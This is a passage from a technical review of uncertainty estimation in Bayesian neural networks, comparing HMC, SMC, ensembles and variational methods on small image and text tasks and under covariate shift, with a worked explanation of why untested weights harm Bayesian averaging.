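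3. Choose $N$ particles at random according to these scores, so that good particles multiply and poor ones disappear.
4. Move each particle by a few HMC steps aimed at the new intermediate distribution.
5. Return to step 2 until $\lambda=1$.

How much $\lambda$ rises at each step depends on the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared scores. If one of ten particles has half the total score and the other nine share the rest equally, the effective sample size is 3.6. Liang and colleagues choose each $\lambda'$ so that the effective sample size falls to $N/2$.

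### Combining parallel runs

Both methods can run on many processors at once. For HMC, Liang and colleagues start many short chains, keep a sample from each and average the predictions equally. For SMC, they run $P$ separate populations and weight each by its estimate $Z_p$ of $p(D)$, the probability of the training labels averaged over the prior:

$$\hat p(y\mid x)=\sum_{p=1}^{P}\frac{Z_p}{\sum_{r}Z_r}\cdot\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}p(y\mid x,w_{i,p})$$

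Each run also gives $Z_p$, the product of its average unscaled scores from step 2. Under standard assumptions, the expected squared error of the weighted estimate is at most a constant divided by $NP$. But the weights can be very uneven. If $\ln Z_p$ differs by 5 between two runs, the one with the larger $Z_p$ gets 99.3% of their combined weight.

More processors can't replace longer runs, because each chain must run long enough for its samples to stop depending on its starting point. In a test on film reviews with a network of 98,690 weights, 32 HMC chains, each run for 45 epochs (passes through the training data), had an accuracy of 82.5%. Using 256 such chains raised it only to 82.8%, whereas long runs reached 88.7%. For a small digit network, each chain needed at least about 1,000 to 10,000 epochs in sequence.

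### Moving between a point estimate and the posterior

Liang and colleagues avoid some of this cost by changing the prior. The original prior is a Gaussian centred on zero with variance $v$ for every weight. They first find the MAP estimate $\hat w$, then sample from

$$\pi_s(w)\propto p(D\mid w)\;\mathcal N(w;\,\hat w,\,s v I),\qquad 0<s<\tfrac12$$

As $s$ approaches 0, the samples collapse onto the MAP estimate. When $s$ is at least one half, the prior's centre moves back to zero, and $s=1$ gives the original posterior. In the main digit experiment, $v$ and $s were both 0.1, so the new prior gave each weight a standard deviation of 0.1 around its MAP value, compared with 0.32 around zero under the original prior.

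The narrower distribution is easier to sample, but $s$ also limits how uncertain the model can be. Weights that the training data don't constrain have variance $sv$ instead of $v$. The method also uses the training data twice, once to find $\hat w$ and again in the likelihood. In the earlier example of a cow on sand, the MAP classifier gave "camel" a probability of 0.95 and the Laplace average lowered it to 0.88. Repeating that calculation with the prior centred on the MAP weights and $s=0.1$ gives 0.95 again. The smaller variance removes most of the correction, and using the data twice removes the rest.

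### Three small tasks

| | Digits | Film reviews | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 1,200 MNIST images of 0 to 7 | 25,000 IMDb reviews, positive or negative | 50,000 CIFAR-10 images |
| Network | One small convolutional layer and one linear layer | One linear layer on fixed features from a language model | One linear layer on fixed features from a ResNet-50 |
| Weights sampled | 6,320 | 1,538 | 20,490 |
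| Unfamiliar inputs | 8s, 9s, noisy digits, white noise | Text and raw records about household appliances, Latin filler | CIFAR-100 objects, corrupted CIFAR-10 images, house numbers |

The ensembles had 10 or 80 networks. HMC used 10 or 80 chains, and SMC used one or eight populations of 10 particles. Liang and colleagues repeated each experiment five times. For the digits, they also ran one long HMC chain on the full posterior as a reference.

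In the table of digit results, the three entropies in each group are averages for correct answers, wrong answers and unfamiliar inputs, in that order. All entropies are in nats, and the maximum for eight classes is 2.08. Values marked ≈ follow from the average over all test digits and the accuracy.

| Method | Accuracy | NLL | Predictive entropy | Epistemic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 92.3% | 0.253 | ≈0.19 / 0.76 / 0.77 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
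| Ensemble, 10 networks | 92.4% | 0.246 | 0.19 / 0.79 / 0.85 | 0.01 / 0.06 / 0.12 |
| SMC, 10 particles, $s=0.1$ | 92.2% | 0.267 | ≈0.15 / 0.70 / 0.83 | 0.03 / 0.13 / 0.20 |
| SMC, 8 × 10 particles, $s=0.1$ | 93.3% | 0.226 | 0.14 / 0.71 / 0.98 | 0.06 / 0.27 / 0.38 |
| HMC, 10 chains, $s=0.1$ | 93.0% | 0.233 | 0.23 / 0.91 / 1.03 | 0.06 / 0.27 / 0.46 |
| HMC, 80 chains, $s=0.1$ | 93.1% | 0.231 | 0.26 / 0.94 / 1.09 | 0.07 / 0.30 / 0.53 |
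| Long HMC run, $s=1$ | 93.6% | 0.222 | ≈0.26 / 0.97 / 1.17 | 0.10 / 0.41 / 0.71 |

Liang and colleagues conclude that deep ensembles systematically underestimate epistemic entropy. On these digits, the long run gives about seven times as much epistemic entropy on wrong answers as the ensemble does. Adding more networks doesn't close the gap, since an ensemble of 80 still gives only 0.06.

The samplers look worse when judged by predictive entropy. SMC had more disagreement than the ensemble but lower predictive entropy on wrong answers, lower even than the MAP network's. Its individual particles were so confident that predictive entropy stayed low despite their disagreement. Someone using predictive entropy to choose which answers to check would therefore have found SMC's errors on familiar digits harder to spot, though SMC was also more confident in its correct answers.

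With ten networks each, HMC had higher average predictive entropy than the ensemble, both on errors (0.91 against 0.79) and on correct answers (0.23 against 0.19). Both averages rose by a similar proportion, so much of the change may be a change of scale. The averages also don't give the share of errors with entropy near zero, which a histogram would show. HMC could have raised the average on errors by increasing entropy on the less confident errors while leaving the most confident ones unchanged.

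### Had the samplers converged?

SMC and HMC target the same distribution for a given $s$, so their entropies should agree once both have run long enough, but on wrong answers the 80 SMC particles had a predictive entropy of 0.71 and the 80 HMC chains had 0.94. Liang and colleagues list a value of 0.85 for a long run that appears to use the same model with $s=0.1$, so the chains' extra uncertainty was probably left over from their random starting points. The ensemble's entropy of 0.79 was closer to the long run's than either sampler's was.

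The reference run hadn't converged either. Its accuracy was 93.6% after 20,000 epochs, 94.8% after 200,000 and 95.1% after 1.8 million. Predictive entropy on wrong answers rose from 0.97 to 1.06 over the same period. The full posterior thus seems to be more accurate and more uncertain than the table shows, so the ensemble probably falls further short of it.

The short budget did not provide that benefit. With $s=1$ and 160 epochs, HMC had an accuracy of only 78.4%, and its epistemic entropy was high but barely distinguished wrong answers (0.33) from correct ones (0.30).

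The ensemble and the HMC sampler used about the same total number of training epochs, but the sampler takes longer when the networks are trained in parallel. Ten ensemble members took about 176 epochs each, or 1,760 in total. Ten HMC chains took 160 epochs each, and the MAP estimate that anchors them took another 160, which also makes 1,760. The chains can't start until the MAP estimate is ready, so on ten processors the sampler needs the time of about 320 epochs, compared with 176 for the ensemble. Liang and colleagues describe the times as approximately equal, which leaves out the MAP run. At prediction time, ten sampled networks require the same computation as ten ensemble members.

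### Photographs and film reviews

On CIFAR-10, $s$ affected HMC's uncertainty more than the number of chains did. The entropies are in the same order as before, and the maximum is 2.30.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Predictive entropy | Epistemic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 90.4% | 0.025 | 0.14 / 0.70 / 0.75 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Ensemble, 10 networks | 90.8% | 0.018 | 0.15 / 0.73 / 0.76 | 0.01 / 0.05 / 0.04 |
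| SMC, 10 particles, $s=0.05$ | 89.3% | 0.035 | 0.14 / 0.66 / 0.66 | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 |
| SMC, 8 × 10 particles, $s=0.05$ | 90.6% | 0.010 | 0.13 / 0.67 / 0.84 | 0.04 / 0.16 / 0.17 |
| HMC, 10 chains, $s=0.05$ | 90.7% | 0.007 | 0.19 / 0.81 / 0.87 | 0.04 / 0.18 / 0.19 |
| HMC, 10 chains, $s=0.2$ | 90.2% | 0.025 | 0.27 / 0.92 / 1.01 | 0.12 / 0.41 / 0.45 |

Raising $s$ from 0.05 to 0.2 more than doubled HMC's epistemic entropy in every group, but it also nearly quadrupled the calibration error on familiar images, back to the MAP network's level. Using 80 chains instead of 10 at $s=0.2$ raised the calibration error further, to 0.035, which suggests the model had become underconfident.

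The particles in a single SMC population showed almost no disagreement. Repeated selection fills a small population with copies of a few particles, and a few HMC steps may not separate the copies. Using eight populations restored the disagreement because they started independently, but their predictive entropy on wrong answers was still lower than the MAP network's, as it was on the digits.

Of the three groups of unfamiliar photographs, the corrupted images have covariate shift and the other two groups contain novel classes. Liang and colleagues give one average entropy for all corrupted images, whether classified correctly or not, so we can't tell how many of the errors were confident. They calculated each average from only 100 images.

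On IMDb, the variance $v$ of the original prior changed the ranking. With $v=0.025$, sampling was more accurate than the ensemble (86.7% versus 84.8%), but its average predictive entropy on unfamiliar text was lower (0.56 nats with ten HMC chains, versus 0.62). Its epistemic entropy was about ten times higher than the ensemble's, but both values were below 0.001.

With $v=1$ and $s=0.35$, ten HMC chains had an epistemic entropy of about 0.07 on unfamiliar text. The ensemble's value was about 0.03 in one table of results and about 0.06 in another. With $s=0.1$, HMC's value was 0.04, so whether its chains disagreed more than the ensemble's members at that setting depends on the table. The ensemble was also at a disadvantage at $v=1$ because its members stopped training after about 27 epochs on average, while the MAP network stopped after 52. The ensemble's accuracy was 87.8%, slightly below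 the MAP network's 88.0%.

The calibration figures for IMDb look wrong. At $v=1$, the MAP network has a reported ECE of 0.435, but with its accuracy of 88% and average entropy of 0.31 nats, the ECE can't exceed about 0.34. The Brier score is a safer guide, and HMC's is slightly better (0.083) than those of MAP (0.087) and the ensemble (0.089).

Liang and colleagues also trained a second, small classifier to reject both wrong answers and unfamiliar inputs, based on entropies and top probabilities. On the digits, its AUROC was 0.828 with the MAP network, 0.855 with the ensemble and 0.885 with ten HMC chains. On film reviews, ten HMC chains scored slightly higher than the ensemble with $v=0.025$ (0.905 to 0.896), but the ensemble scored higher with $v=1$ (0.959 to 0.943). The second classifier was trained on the same kinds of unfamiliar input it was tested on, so these figures don't measure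 how well it would handle an unforeseen shift.

The last two tasks test Bayesian averaging only over the final layer, because the features come from a single large pretrained network. If that network gives an unfamiliar object the same features as cats, every sampled layer receives the same misleading input. The digit network has no fixed features, but it is tiny and was trained on only 1,200 images, which leaves many weight settings that fit the data. The sevenfold gap in epistemic entropy may well be smaller for a large network with plenty of data.

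### Bayesian networks and small training sets

Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, also studied scarce data, but with a cheaper approximation. Variational inference chooses a simple distribution $q(w)$ and adjusts it by gradient descent until it resembles the posterior. They used an independent Gaussian for each weight and, on MNIST, minimised

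$$\mathbb E_q[-\ln p(D\mid w)]+0.1\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p(w))$$

The standard objective uses 1 instead of 0.1. Lowering this value weakens the prior's influence, so $q$ approximates a distribution that relies more on the data than the posterior does. They averaged 500 networks drawn from $q$ and compared them with one ordinary network on unfamiliar images from four other datasets. The table gives the average AUROC for detecting these images.

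| Training images | Accuracy, ordinary / Bayesian | Ordinary network, entropy | Bayesian, predictive entropy | Bayesian, epistemic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 MNIST | 84.2% / 92.6% | 0.47 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 MNIST | 88.3% / 95.2% | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 5,000 MNIST | 97.0% / 97.9% | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 5,000 CIFAR-10 | 86.1% / 88.0% | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.69 |

With 500 training images, the ordinary network's entropy was little better than chance at detecting two of the four unfamiliar datasets, with AUROCs of 0.52 and 0.54, and reached 0.66 on a third. On the fourth, Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, the network was usually more certain about the unfamiliar characters than about digits. Its AUROC was 0.15, compared with 0.99 for Bayesian predictive entropy. Part of the Bayesian network's advantage with 500 images may come from its being a better classifier.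 With 5,000 images, the two networks' accuracies were within a percentage point of each other, but the gap in detection was still wide.

The gain almost disappeared on CIFAR-10, where both networks started from weights trained on ImageNet. Epistemic entropy did much worse there than the ordinary network's entropy. Raina and Schmah blame the prior, a single Gaussian for each weight, because the MNIST networks used a more flexible mixture of two Gaussians. The two experiments also differ in architecture, pretraining and images, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

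The comparison does not include a deep ensemble, which might have produced much of the same improvement over one network. With 1,000 MNIST images, a score based on the averaged logits and their distance from those of the training examples reached an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.92 for predictive entropy. With the ordinary network, the same kind of score reached 0.87, compared with 0.73 for entropy.

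### Six classifiers on synthetic data

Synthetic data have the advantage that the experimenter knows the true class probabilities. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, used three such datasets with two classes to compare six methods:

- an ordinary ensemble of neural networks
- an ensemble with a loss designed to make its members disagree
- evidential deep learning, in which one network predicts a distribution over the class probabilities
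- Monte Carlo dropout
- Gaussian process classification
- a Dirichlet process mixture model, which describes how the inputs of each class are distributed

Grefsrud and colleagues asked whether the probabilities were calibrated, whether uncertainty fell with more training data, and whether it rose away from the data. All six methods were reasonably well calibrated on the test sets. None of the four neural network methods consistently became more uncertain where training data were missing. They warn against generalising beyond their three datasets and the methods they tested.

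They explain why good calibration gives so little assurance with an example that needs no network. Suppose that in some region of inputs, $k$ of $n$ training examples belong to class 1. With a symmetric Beta prior of strength $a$ on the probability of class 1, the Bayesian estimate is

$$\frac{k+a}{n+2a}$$

After a single example, of class 1, the estimate is 1 if $a=0$, 2/3 if $a=1$ and 0.52 if $a=10$. After 1,000 examples, 900 of them in class 1, the three estimates are 0.900, 0.899 and 0.892. These priors would barely differ on a calibration test with familiar data, yet $a=0$ gives complete certainty after one example. Biasing the estimate towards 0.5 makes it much safer when data are scarce, with only a slight error when there are plenty.

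The prior mattered in all three studies. When Liang and colleagues changed $s$ and $v$, the amount of disagreement changed, and sometimes the ranking of methods did too. Raina and Schmah suspect that their prior degraded epistemic entropy on CIFAR-10. Performance on familiar inputs was a poor guide to uncertainty on unfamiliar ones. On MNIST with 5,000 images, two networks with nearly equal accuracy had AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.96 for detecting unfamiliar inputs. On the synthetic data, well-calibrated neural methods did not reliably become uncertain away from the training examples.

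The studies agree less on whether averaging solves the problem. Liang and colleagues and Raina and Schmah found that Bayesian networks usually detected unfamiliar inputs better than a single network, while Grefsrud and colleagues found that none of the neural methods they tested was consistent. These findings are compatible because a method can improve detection on average across a few chosen datasets without becoming more uncertain everywhere it lacks training data. Grefsrud and colleagues also didn't test HMC, so their result doesn't show how a neural network would behave with a well-sampled posterior.

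## Near-exact Bayesian averaging under shift

Two studies from 2021 sampled the posteriors of image classifiers much more thoroughly than the small experiments did, and on larger tasks. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran HMC on the 20-layer network ResNet-20 with 40,960 CIFAR-10 training images. They used "full-batch" HMC, which computes every gradient on the whole training set, because gradients from random subsets add noise that biases the samples.

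Each sample took 70,248 leapfrog steps, or about an hour on 512 of Google's TPU chips. Three chains gave 720 samples after a warm-up period. The whole run needed as much computation as 60 million epochs of ordinary training, about 2,400 times as much as the ensemble of 50 networks used for comparison. It was intended as a reference for what Bayesian averaging does when the approximation is good, not as a practical method.

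The samples still aren't exact. The chains made similar predictions for most test images, but some individual weights had clearly different distributions across chains. One chain gave the same answer as the other two combined on 94% of ordinary test images and 86% of corrupted ones, so the reference is less precise under shift.

In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) followed up with networks small enough for many runs. They used a five-layer convolutional network on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 256 units on MNIST. They took 90 samples from one HMC chain and compared them with a MAP network and an ensemble of ten networks. Taking 1,200 samples instead of 100 changed accuracy on most corruptions by less than a percentage point.

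Neither study used data augmentation, which trains a network on randomly altered copies of each image and doesn't fit neatly into Bayes' rule. Ordinary networks and ensembles usually train with it, so they would probably be more accurate in normal use than they were in these studies.

### Familiar images and novel classes

Bayesian averaging did better on familiar images in the ResNet-20 results. The AUROC figures measure how well a low maximum class probability identifies images from unfamiliar datasets.

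| | MAP | Ensemble of 50 | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 83.4% | 88.5% | 89.6% |
| Accuracy, corrupted CIFAR-10 | 71.0% | 77.0% | 70.9% |
| AUROC, CIFAR-100 objects | not reported | 0.853 | 0.857 |
| AUROC, house numbers | not reported | 0.853 | 0.881 |

HMC detected novel classes slightly better than the ensemble, with most of the gain on house numbers. A specialised method based on the distance between an image's internal features and those of the training images beat both, scoring 0.882 and 0.991.

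Izmailov and colleagues also plotted entropy histograms for the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. The MAP network and the ensemble made more confident predictions than HMC. The MAP network was very overconfident, while HMC and the ensemble were somewhat underconfident. The ensemble was better calibrated than HMC, so some of HMC's extra entropy on these images was unnecessary.

The individual HMC samples were often very confident. For some test images, one sample gave the true class a probability near 1 and another a probability near 0. The average was well calibrated only because the samples disagreed, so here disagreement did prevent confident errors.

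### Accuracy under corruption

The advantage disappeared when the images were corrupted. Averaged over 16 corruptions and five intensities, HMC was about as accurate as the MAP network and six points less accurate than the ensemble. At high intensities it was less accurate than the MAP network too. The most striking case was pixelation, which replaces blocks of an image with single colours. At the highest intensity, HMC was 44% accurate and the MAP network was 69% accurate, although HMC was more than five points better on clean images.

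The small networks had the same problem. On clean MNIST digits, the fully connected network's accuracy was 98.5% with MAP and 98.2% with HMC. Gaussian noise reduced it to 70.6% with MAP and 43.2% with HMC, and a brightness change reduced it to 50.6% and 22.3%. HMC was about as accurate as MAP on a few corruptions, such as added stripes (34.8% and 34.1%). The convolutional network did even worse with HMC on brighter digits. When Izmailov and colleagues gave it a prior with heavier tails than a Gaussian, its accuracy fell to the level of guessing, while the ensemble stayed above 90%.

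Bayesian averaging had mixed results when the test images came from a different dataset. MNIST classifiers can be tested on cropped, greyscale photographs of house numbers because the classes are the same ten digits. On these photographs, the convolutional network was nearly 20 points less accurate with Bayesian averaging than with MAP or an ensemble. For CIFAR-10 classifiers tested on STL-10, which shares nine classes with CIFAR-10, Bayesian averaging did better than MAP but much worse than the ensemble.

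### Uncertainty apart from accuracy

A model can lose accuracy and still make fewer confident errors, so these results don't settle whether Bayesian averaging gives better uncertainty. NLL and ECE are more informative. For the small CIFAR-10 network, the Bayesian average had better mean NLL and ECE than MAP across the corruptions, though it was less accurate on most of them. This suggests that many of its extra errors had fairly high entropy.

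The Bayesian average didn't consistently beat MAP. It was worse on both measures at the strongest setting of pixelation and of impulse noise, which sets random pixels to extreme values. At high intensities in general, the ensemble was much better than the Bayesian average on both measures. For ResNet-20 at the strongest intensity, the Bayesian average had a slightly worse mean NLL than MAP, and the ECE results were mixed.

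Neither study plotted the entropy of wrong answers on corrupted images, which would have shown directly how many were confident. The NLL results are indirect evidence, since NLL also depends on accuracy. They give a reason to prefer Bayesian averaging to a single small network in the average case, but not to an ensemble under heavy corruption.

### Weights that the data never test

Izmailov and colleagues trace much of the lost accuracy to weights that have no effect on the training predictions. In MNIST, many pixels near the edge are black, with a value of 0, in every training image. A unit in the first hidden layer receives

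$$t=\sum_i x_iw_i+b$$

If pixel $i$ is always 0, its weight $w_i$ is always multiplied by 0, so the likelihood doesn't depend on it. With a prior that treats $w_i$ as independent of the other weights, the posterior splits into two factors:

$$p(w\mid D)=p(w_{\text{rest}}\mid D)\;p(w_i)$$

The weight $w_i$ keeps its prior distribution, however many images are in the training set. Each posterior sample therefore draws $w_i$ at random from the prior. The MAP estimate instead sets $w_i$ to the value with the highest prior density, which is 0 for the usual Gaussian prior.

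Suppose that 100 pixels are black in all the training images and that their weights have a prior variance of 1/100, the value used in the MNIST experiments. On an ordinary digit, these pixels contribute nothing. If a corruption sets them all to an intensity of 1, the change in $t$ is the sum of 100 independent weights:

$$\mathrm{Var}\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{100}1\cdot w_i\Bigr)=100\times\tfrac1{100}=1$$

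The unit's input therefore shifts by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 across the posterior samples. At an intensity of 0.1, the standard deviation would be 0.1. In the MAP network the shift is 0, because all 100 weights are 0. The training images determine how the network treats the digit in the middle, but each posterior sample responds to the corruption in its own random way.

This noise wouldn't change the predicted class if it went straight into the logit of a two-class model. If the right class has a logit of 1 relative to the other, its probability is 0.73. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 lowers this to about 0.70, by the approximate formula for averaging over a Gaussian logit. More noise would bring it closer to 0.5 but never below. Izmailov and colleagues prove the equivalent result for linear regression. With a prior centred on zero, a shift away from the training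 inputs, as one would want, only adds uncertainty and leaves the average prediction unchanged.

A hidden layer removes this protection. Suppose the noise $\varepsilon$ passes through a ReLU, so that $h=\max(0,\varepsilon)$, and the right class has a logit of $1-4h$. With no corruption, $h=0$ and the right class again gets a probability of 0.73. With noise, half the samples have a negative $\varepsilon$, so $h$ stays at 0 and they still give 0.73. The other half give an average of about 0.24. The overall average is 0.49, so Bayesian averaging now picks the wrong class, while the MAP network still gives 0.73 to the right class. With much stronger noise, the average would approach 0.37.

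In this example, averaging replaces a correct answer with a wrong but uncertain one. The prediction's entropy is 0.69 nats at first, the maximum for two classes, and about 0.66 nats with the strongest noise. This result fits the pattern of lower accuracy with a reasonable NLL.

The damage also appears in single samples. Izmailov and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3 to MNIST digits. An ordinary network's accuracy was near 60%, but a single HMC sample's was only about 20%. Averaging more than makes up for the weakness of individual samples on clean images, but on very noisy images the average is still less accurate than an ordinary network.

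### Any linear dependence has the same effect

Black pixels are the simplest case of a more general rule. Suppose that every training input satisfies a linear equation $\sum_i c_ix_i=c_0$, so that all the inputs lie on a flat surface in the input space. Izmailov and colleagues prove that, for independent Gaussian priors with equal variance on the first layer's weights and biases, the combination

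$$\sum_i c_iw_i-c_0b$$

keeps its prior distribution in the posterior, while MAP sets it to 0. (The constants are scaled so that their squares, including $c_0^2$, sum to 1.) When a test input leaves the surface, the Bayesian prediction depends on how far it has moved and the MAP prediction doesn't.

For example, suppose two neighbouring pixels are equal in every training image, and the data require their weights to sum to 2. MAP gives each a weight of 1. The posterior also includes pairs such as 1.7 and 0.3, or −0.4 and 2.4, which give the same output as long as the pixels match. If a corruption turns one pixel off, networks with different pairs give different outputs.

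A convolutional network passes the same small filter over every part of the image, so a weight isn't tied to one pixel, and the rule applies to the patches the filter covers. This explains why the type of corruption matters. Sliding a digit sideways hardly changes the patches, and Bayesian convolutional networks handled it well. Gaussian noise produces patches unlike any in the training set, and it did much more harm.

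Izmailov and colleagues checked the explanation by adding noise to MNIST digits in chosen directions. MAP and the Bayesian average were about equally robust to noise along the 50 directions in which the training images vary most. MAP was very robust to noise along the 50 directions in which they vary least, but the Bayesian average was not. The sampled weights along these low-variance directions were distributed almost exactly as in the prior.

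A small training set leaves more directions untested. With 50 MNIST images, MAP was 66.4% accurate and HMC was 53.4%. With 100 images the figures were 74.3% and 65.4%, and with 1,000 they were almost equal. Scarce data don't always put Bayesian methods at a disadvantage, though. Raina and Schmah's Bayesian network did much better than an ordinary one when trained on 500 images, but it used a different prior and an approximation that needs less computation than HMC.

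### Why ensembles escape

Each member of a deep ensemble is close to a MAP estimate, so its weights along untested directions are close to 0. These weights start small, and weight decay shrinks them during training. Izmailov and colleagues found that networks trained without weight decay were still fairly robust if their starting weights were small, and that large starting weights reduced robustness to most corruptions. An ensemble can therefore average over different solutions for the digit without adding random responses to the border. Several Bayesian approximations that need less computation, including SWAG and Monte Carlo dropout, benefit similarly because they stay close to an ordinary trained network.

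The same property made the members of an ensemble agree on the wrong answer for a cow on sand. Shape and background were also linearly dependent in those training images, but the MAP answer for the cow was wrong, so the posterior's extra uncertainty was useful. With a brightened border, the MAP answer is usually right and the random weights do harm. Applying Bayes' rule to the training data does not distinguish the two cases.

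Sampling closer to the MAP estimate reduces the problem. Izmailov and colleagues sharpened the posterior by raising its density to the power $1/T$. With the "temperature" $T$ set to 0.001, HMC handled noisy MNIST digits about as well as an ordinary network. In the follow-up study, $T=0.01$ improved results on some kinds of noise but gave little benefit on average, and it made results worse for brightness and stripes. Liang and colleagues' narrower prior, centred on the MAP weights, would also help. With $s=0.1$, the standard deviation in the 100-pixel example falls from 1 to 0.32. But both changes also remove some of the disagreement that makes Bayesian averaging useful on novel classes.

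### A test with spurious features

Corruption adds a signal that was absent from training. Izmailov and colleagues tested the opposite case, in which a network learns to rely on a spurious feature that later disappears. In Shift-MNIST, ten pixels in each training image perfectly identify the digit's class. The test images lack this feature, so a network that learned to use it loses accuracy. The "covariance prior" is a modified prior that Izmailov and colleagues designed for corrupted images.

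| | Convolutional accuracy | Convolutional NLL | Fully connected accuracy | Fully connected NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 48.6% | 2.206 | 88.7% | 0.527 |
| Deep ensemble | 73.0% | 1.041 | 88.7% | 0.527 |
| Bayesian average, Gaussian prior | 64.3% | 1.326 | 90.8% | 0.598 |
| Bayesian average, covariance prior | 64.4% | 1.450 | 87.0% | 1.146 |

With the convolutional network, the Bayesian average was much better than MAP but clearly worse than the ensemble, on both accuracy and NLL. The ensemble gained 24 points over a single network, so its members must have relied on the clue to different degrees. In the linear cow example, by contrast, all the members shared the same shortcut because training had only one solution.

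With the fully connected network, the Bayesian average was the most accurate method, but it gave the true class a very low probability often enough that its NLL, which penalizes confident errors, was worse than MAP's. The ensemble barely improved on MAP. One artificial dataset and two small networks can't establish a general ranking, but the test shows that Bayesian averaging can help with this kind of shift.

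### Priors designed for corruption

If the prior determines the untested weights, changing the prior is the obvious repair. Standard alternatives didn't work. Izmailov and colleagues tried several shapes and widths of prior on MNIST, and none matched MAP across all the corruptions. They then designed a prior for the first layer, called EmpCov, from the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the training inputs:

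$$p(w^{1})=\mathcal N(0,\;\alpha\Sigma+\epsilon I)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the overall scale and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The prior lets weights vary widely only along directions in which the training images vary. A pixel that is always black has zero variance, so its weight has a prior variance of only $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.0001$, the 100 bright pixels would shift the hidden unit by a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1. The prior uses the training images but not their labels.

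The EmpCov prior made Bayesian averaging competitive with ensembles for the fully connected network on MNIST and the convolutional network on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the version with EmpCov was the only Bayesian one that consistently matched the ensemble on NLL and ECE. For the convolutional network on MNIST, EmpCov raised accuracy from 32.7% to 58.3% under Gaussian noise and from 90.7% to 96.5% under impulse noise.

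It didn't repair everything. On CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, the Bayesian average was still less accurate than MAP. For the convolutional network on MNIST, EmpCov gave little help with brightness or fog and made stripes slightly worse. Brightness and fog raise the average value of the pixels. Adding a constant $c$ to every pixel changes a filter's output by

$$c\sum_{a,b}w_{a,b}$$

and if this is a large negative number, the ReLU that follows outputs 0 everywhere and the digit disappears. Izmailov and colleagues therefore tried a second prior that keeps the sum of each filter's weights near 0. It greatly improved accuracy under brightness and fog but didn't help with Gaussian noise.

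EmpCov also failed on Shift-MNIST, where it made NLL worse for both networks. The ten revealing pixels vary a great deal in the training images, so the prior allows them large weights. The covariance of the training images doesn't show which features will still be useful after a shift.

Wang and Aitchison (2022), in *Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks*, corrected the inputs instead of the weights. Their method, ShiftMatch, takes a batch of corrupted test images and transforms the features in every layer so that their averages and spatial correlations match those from training. For one feature $h$, with averages $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$, the transformation amounts to

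$$h'=\frac{\sigma_{\text{train}}}{\sigma_{\text{test}}}\,(h-\mu_{\text{test}})+\mu_{\text{train}}$$

A pixel that was always black in training has $\mu_{\text{train}}=\sigma_{\text{train}}=0$, so the formula sets it to black at test time and its random weight has no effect. ShiftMatch leaves the training data unchanged, so Wang and Aitchison could apply it to the stored ResNet-20 samples without running HMC again.

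At the highest corruption level, ShiftMatch improved the HMC Bayesian average by 24.6 points and the ensemble by 12.4. The larger gain for HMC fits the explanation based on untested weights. ShiftMatch also put the Bayesian average ahead of a plain ensemble, but that ensemble hadn't used any information from the corrupted images. ShiftMatch needs a batch of these images to estimate the test statistics, so it can't correct an odd image that arrives alone.

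### A prior that depends on the test input

Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, aim to raise uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs. In ordinary Bayesian averaging, a new input $x^*$ has no effect on the distribution of the weights. They make the prior depend on the new input and on the training inputs:

$$p(w\mid x_{1:N},x^*)\;\propto\;\prod_{x\in\{x_1,\dots,x_N,\,x^*\}}\;\prod_{k=1}^{K}p(y=k\mid x,w)$$

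This is equivalent to adding invented examples in which each input appears once with every possible label. These examples pull the predictions towards uniform, and the real labels counteract that pull at the training inputs. Because $x^*$ has no real label, only weights constrained by the training data can support a confident prediction there.

Suppose a two-class logistic model has one feature that is 0 throughout training but nonzero in $x^*$. The feature's weight can move the logit $a$ at $x^*$ to any value without affecting the training predictions. Under the prior, $a$ has a density proportional to $\sigma(a)\,\sigma(-a)$, which is symmetric around 0, so the averaged probability is exactly 0.5, however small the feature's value is. The exact version would therefore rule out a confident error on a brightened border, but it would also discard everything the model learned about the digit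 because of one faint pixel.

In practice, the method may behave less drastically. Slavutsky and Blei apply it only to the last layer and use a second network to produce a Gaussian approximation to the posterior for each input. They prepare this second network for shifts by training it on many small random subsets of the training data, whose distributions differ by chance.

In a synthetic test with a gap in the training data, the method had the lowest calibration error of the four methods compared, and its uncertainty was highest in the gap. It was also the most accurate in three tests with corrupted CIFAR-10 images and three with photographs of faces. But these six results measure accuracy, so they don't show whether the method made fewer confident errors. A tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images were also corrupted, which makes the shift milder than in the HMC studies. The tests compared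 the method only with others that estimate uncertainty from distance to the training data, not with MAP, an ensemble or HMC. The proposal is promising in principle, but these tests don't show whether it solves the problem found with HMC.

### Is more uncertainty the right response?

One could defend the HMC results by arguing that Bayesian averaging worked as intended. The training data contain no information about the effect of noise in a pixel that never varied, so the model's predictions should become uncertain when that noise appears, and users should treat the uncertainty as a warning instead of relying on the answer.

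Izmailov and colleagues object that the corrupted images are still clearly recognisable, and that a good measure of uncertainty should not be close to its maximum when an image is only slightly unusual. They also point out that accuracy under shift and detection of unfamiliar inputs need not trade off, since ensembles improve on a single network in both.

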